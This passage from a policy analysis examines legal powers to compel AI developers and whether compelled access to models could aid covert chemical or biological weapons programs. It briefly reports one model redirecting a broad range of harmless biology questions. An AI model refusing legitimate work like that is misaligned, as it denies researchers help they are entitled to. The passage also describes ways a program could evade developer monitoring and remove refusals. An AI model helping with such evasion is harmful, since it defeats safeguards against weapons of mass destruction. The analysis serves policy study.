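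The law's purpose is a stronger barrier. The new ability must help the domestic security service, ASIO, or the police and similar bodies with national security or serious crime. The defense department cannot ask for a notice, and Australia's foreign intelligence and signals agencies can only make voluntary requests. ASIO might argue that it needs a model that answers questions about explosives to assess a terrorist threat, but a weapons program would fall outside the law. Official reports on police use in the law's early years recorded dozens of voluntary requests and no technical capability notices. The reports do not cover ASIO, so they are weaker evidence about national security cases.

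The table compares the powers. The last column is a judgment based on the wording of each law, because no court appears to have ruled on how any of them applies to model weights.

| Power | Trigger and decision | Court review | Payment | Secrecy | Known use on software or AI | Model weights (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French requisition | Threat to the nation: Council of Ministers. Defense emergency: prime minister | Administrative courts | Direct and certain losses | Past decrees public | None | Possible for temporary use |
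| French priority order | Existing defense contract: government | Administrative courts | Contract price; possibly compensation | Yearly report to Parliament | None | Only if the contract covers them |
| British technical capability notice | Surveillance needs: home secretary and judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Contribution to costs | Recipient may not disclose | Apple, reportedly | Very unlikely |
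| British national security notice | National security: minister and judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Contribution to costs | Recipient may not disclose | None known | Possible for intelligence services |
| British emergency regulations | War or grave emergency: King or senior minister, then Parliament | Ordinary courts | Depends on the regulations | Public | Never used | Possible if weights are property |
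| British Crown use of patents | Services of the Crown: any department | Ordinary courts | Agreed or set by a court | Owner normally told | None known on AI | No |
| Canada's Defence Production Act | Defense purchase: minister | Ordinary courts | Contract price | Depends on the contract | No known compulsion | By agreement only, on the better reading |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | National emergency: cabinet, then Parliament | Federal Court | Reasonable compensation | Orders normally public | None on AI | Possible |
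| EU priority order | Supply crisis: Council activates the regime | EU courts | Contract price | Depends on the order | None known | Doubtful |
| Australian technical capability notice | Security or serious crime: attorney-general and communications minister | Constitutional review | Costs, normally without profit | Disclosure is a crime | None in early police reports | Possible for ASIO or police, not for defense |

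## Judging what access would give a chemical or biological weapons program

A defense ministry can lawfully use an AI model for many kinds of weapons work, but not for chemical or biological weapons, which almost every state, including the US, China, France, Britain, Canada and Australia, has promised by treaty never to make. A government that wanted a model for such a program would have to hide that purpose, and the demands on a developer that give the government the most control are not always the easiest to hide.

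### What the law forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975. In Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article III forbids members to help anyone else obtain biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to enforce the ban at home, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. Article I does not mention use, but members reaffirmed in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* that using such weapons effectively violates the article.

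The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, similarly bans making or using chemical weapons or helping anyone else to do so. Unlike the biological treaty, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions software. A state may own a model that can provide a great deal of dangerous biological information, but it violates the Biological Weapons Convention if it uses the model to develop a banned weapon.

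Congress made it a crime to violate either ban, so the bans apply to people as well as to the state. Under 18 U.S.C. § 175, anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. So can anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to do so. An engineer who retrained a model for a biological weapons program would run a serious risk of prosecution if they knew its purpose, but not if officials had deceived them about it, because the crime requires knowledge.

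Section 229 makes it unlawful to develop, produce or use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way" another person to do so. It exempts government agencies only for keeping, transferring or receiving a chemical weapon "pending destruction". Congress gave agencies no exemption for developing or producing one, which is strong evidence that the ban covers the Pentagon. Section 175 applies to "whoever" commits the offense. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a wiretapping ban that applied to any "person" covered federal agents, so officials could not rely on a word as general as "whoever" to exclude them.

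Enforcement is less certain. The Justice Department, which is part of the same executive branch as the Pentagon, would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon the people involved. But the criminal bans are harder to remove than the treaties. A president might try to withdraw from either treaty with about three months' notice, while only Congress could repeal the criminal bans.

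A contract for "any lawful use" therefore does not permit the Pentagon to develop a chemical or biological weapon, and an order compelling a company to help develop one would also be unlawful. The Defense Production Act protects companies that comply with its orders, but a court would be unlikely to extend that protection to a crime under another federal law.

The contract term matters more for borderline work. A developer's usage policy can bar a whole subject, but criminal law depends mainly on the purpose of the work. A developer that keeps its own ban can refuse a project that it thinks is offensive rather than defensive, but one that has agreed to allow any lawful use must rely on the government's assurance that the project is defensive.

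China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 similarly forbids developing biological weapons or helping others to develop them. A Chinese developer could argue that a demand for such help is not "in accordance with the law", as the National Intelligence Law requires. The wording of the laws would support this argument well, but the developer would struggle to find a court willing to hear it.

### Who decides what counts as defensive

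US criminal law on biological and chemical weapons permits defensive research. Section 175, which covers biological weapons, defines "for use as a weapon" to include any purpose other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". When Congress passed the section in 1990, it said it did not intend to restrict peaceful science. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* exclude a toxic chemical from the term "chemical weapon" if it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include protection and law enforcement, such as riot control.

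The same experiment can therefore be lawful in one laboratory and a crime in another. Scientists who design vaccines, detectors or protective suits need to know what an attacker could do, and sometimes test part of it themselves. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. Officials considered the work defensive because it measured a threat. Critics replied that Article I's ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective work. The officials could answer that they had not designed the copy for hostile use, but outsiders would have had to take their word for it.

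AI makes this problem harder because a vaccine team and a weapons team might ask a model many of the same questions. A developer cannot reliably tell from the questions alone which team is asking, so it may block many harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's commentary on two Anthropic models released in June 2026, reports that Fable 5 redirects a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to an older model. A biodefense laboratory therefore has a legitimate reason to want a version with fewer safeguards, so its request for one is poor evidence of a weapons program.

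Governments mostly judge their own research. Review groups inside the Defense Department oversee the department's compliance with arms control treaties, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), although Congress can hold hearings and cut budgets. The biological treaty has had no prospect of inspectors since 2001, when the US rejected a draft protocol that would have created them. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint about the treaty's duty to share peaceful biology, notes that without a protocol each state interprets that duty for itself. Each state also decides for itself where defensive research ends and offensive research begins.

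Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but its five permanent members have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. Members of the convention also exchange yearly declarations about their research. Just over 110 of the 186 members submitted one in 2024, and nobody checks whether the declarations are complete.

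President Trump has proposed using AI to help oversee the Biological Weapons Convention. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) call the proposal a significant milestone in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*. Software could find patterns in trade records, publications and satellite images, but a state with a banned program would still control what its laboratories disclosed.

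The chemical treaty is stricter. The OPCW routinely inspects declared sites, and any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, though none appears to have done so. Inspectors mainly check chemicals, equipment and records, so they could easily miss a model on an isolated server.

### What each demand would give a secret program

A weapons program would gain very different things from the four demands.

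| Demand | What a weapons program would gain | Who could notice its use |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access | Faster service, with every ban and safeguard still in place | The company, if it runs the machines |
| Same model without usage restrictions | No contractual ban on work that officials call defensive; the model can still refuse | The company, if it runs the machines |
| Copy of the weights | Private use, and a chance to remove the refusals | Only people inside the program |
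| Model retrained without safeguards | A model that no longer refuses | The engineers who retrained it; the company too, if it runs the machines |

Hosted access is risky for a secret program because it leaves records on someone else's computers. Thezvi notes that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. An employee might notice a pattern in the questions, or a court might order the company to produce them. The program could reduce this risk by splitting its questions among several accounts, each with a plausible civilian purpose. If a government contractor runs the machines, as with Claude on the Pentagon's networks, the developer may see nothing.

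A program that obtained both the weights and the retraining would have a model that followed its instructions and no outside record of how it used the model. But if the developer objected, the government would need an order, and more people would learn about the demand.

In the US, a contested order for a retrained model would involve Pentagon lawyers, Commerce Department officials, and the company's executives and engineers. If the company sued, a judge and court staff would also read the filings. Fewer outsiders would know about a secret request under China's intelligence law, but the engineers would still learn that the state wanted an unusual model.

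These people might not learn the purpose of their work. Officials could describe it as vaccine research or intelligence analysis, and most engineers would have no way to check. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian front and tens of thousands of employees. Many people kept the secret for more than a decade while the program violated the treaty, until one senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

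A government with a banned program would therefore have good reason to avoid a formal order. It could download an open-weight model without the developer knowing, as contractors for the PLA already do. It could also buy a license for a defensive laboratory and divert the copy to the banned program. A formal order would be worth the risk only if a closed model helped the program much more than the best open one.

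### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarizes CB-2 as covering weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and gives a moderately resourced team with expert support as an example of who might use such a model.

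In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This warning applies most directly to a ministry that obtains the weights or a retrained model.

Anthropic's later models did not change the overall finding. The company treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

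OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. It rates a model "High" if the model could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some of its models as High in biology as a precaution.

These findings are only a rough guide to what a state would gain. Developers test whether a model gives accurate answers, designs sensible experiments or improves people's plans. These tests cannot show whether a program could produce a weapon, test it in secret and deliver it, or what a government could achieve by training a model further on its own classified research.

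MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the finding depends on tests that people must run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with human experts can be more realistic, but they take time and money, so a developer may struggle to repeat them for each new model, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them either.

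Trials with novices provide even less evidence about what a state laboratory would gain. A novice may receive good advice and still fail for lack of practical skill, while a state laboratory already has skilled staff, equipment and years to correct its mistakes. Its staff might gain little because they already know most of what the model can provide, or gain more than novices because they can act on its advice. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced actors supports the second possibility, but such actors could still have far fewer resources than a state.

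A state with an established program may already employ the experts that a CB-2 model would replace. A state without them could use such a model to start a program. The model could also make a program easier to keep secret, because it could be run with fewer people who might defect. That would appeal even to a government with plenty of scientists.

Anthropic's published exceptions for governments do not cover work on chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may adapt other restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, but only if it judges that the contract and the safeguards limit the harm well enough. But the weapons ban was not one of the two limits the company insisted on in its talks with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had accepted those two, the main barriers to such work would apparently have been criminal law and the model's refusals.

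### Official findings on treaty compliance

The US government publishes a yearly judgment of whether other states keep their arms control promises. The latest edition appears to be the State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024. It distinguishes violations from "compliance concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain.

The department accuses Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programs in violation of the treaty. It is less certain about Iran. It believes Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could use its legitimate health and defensive research to produce them if Iran's leaders asked. But the department does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it admits that it has trouble distinguishing Iran's permitted research from research the treaty would ban.

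The department reported concerns about China but not a violation. Chinese military medical institutions conducted toxin and biotechnology research in 2024 that could have weapons applications. China has filed a declaration every year since 1989, but they all leave out its research on marine toxins. The department also believes China had an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it.

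The report also judges that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported this as a finding that China "is using" AI in its research, which is a much stronger claim than the department's judgment about ability. Because the tools are publicly available, China would not have to compel a developer to gain this ability.

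The department covers chemical weapons in a separate report. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) summarizes an earlier edition, which found that Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar had failed to meet their obligations but reached no conclusion on China. In November 2024, US diplomats told OPCW members that they were worried about China's interest in toxins and in chemical agents based on medicines.

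China rejects such accusations. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China has always supported the complete prohibition and destruction of weapons of mass destruction. After the 2020 edition of the US report, a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fabricating" issues and posing as a judge of other countries, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. In November 2026, the ministry argued that the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China were the main practical obstacle to a world without such weapons. Those weapons date from the Second World War, so they have no bearing on what Chinese laboratories do now.

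Russia called the 2021 edition "information noise" and complained that it lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The complaint has some merit, because the department keeps part of its evidence in classified annexes. The US also finds itself fully compliant in the same report, and no independent body confirms that for its biological research. But the accused governments could do more to answer the charges. North Korea has filed no declaration since 1990, and Chinese officials refused to meet US counterparts about these concerns two years in a row, according to The Washington Times (2022).

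These assessments cite no public evidence connecting compelled access to an AI model with a chemical or biological weapons program. The State Department's biological findings don't mention any AI developer or any order to one. The public disputes over compulsion concern surveillance and autonomous weapons in Anthropic's case and users' data in Apple's. A secret case could still exist, since the unclassified findings cover only 2024 and a government would hide both the order and the program. To prove one, an investigator would need an order or credible testimony that traced the model to a particular laboratory, and separate evidence that the laboratory's work was offensive.
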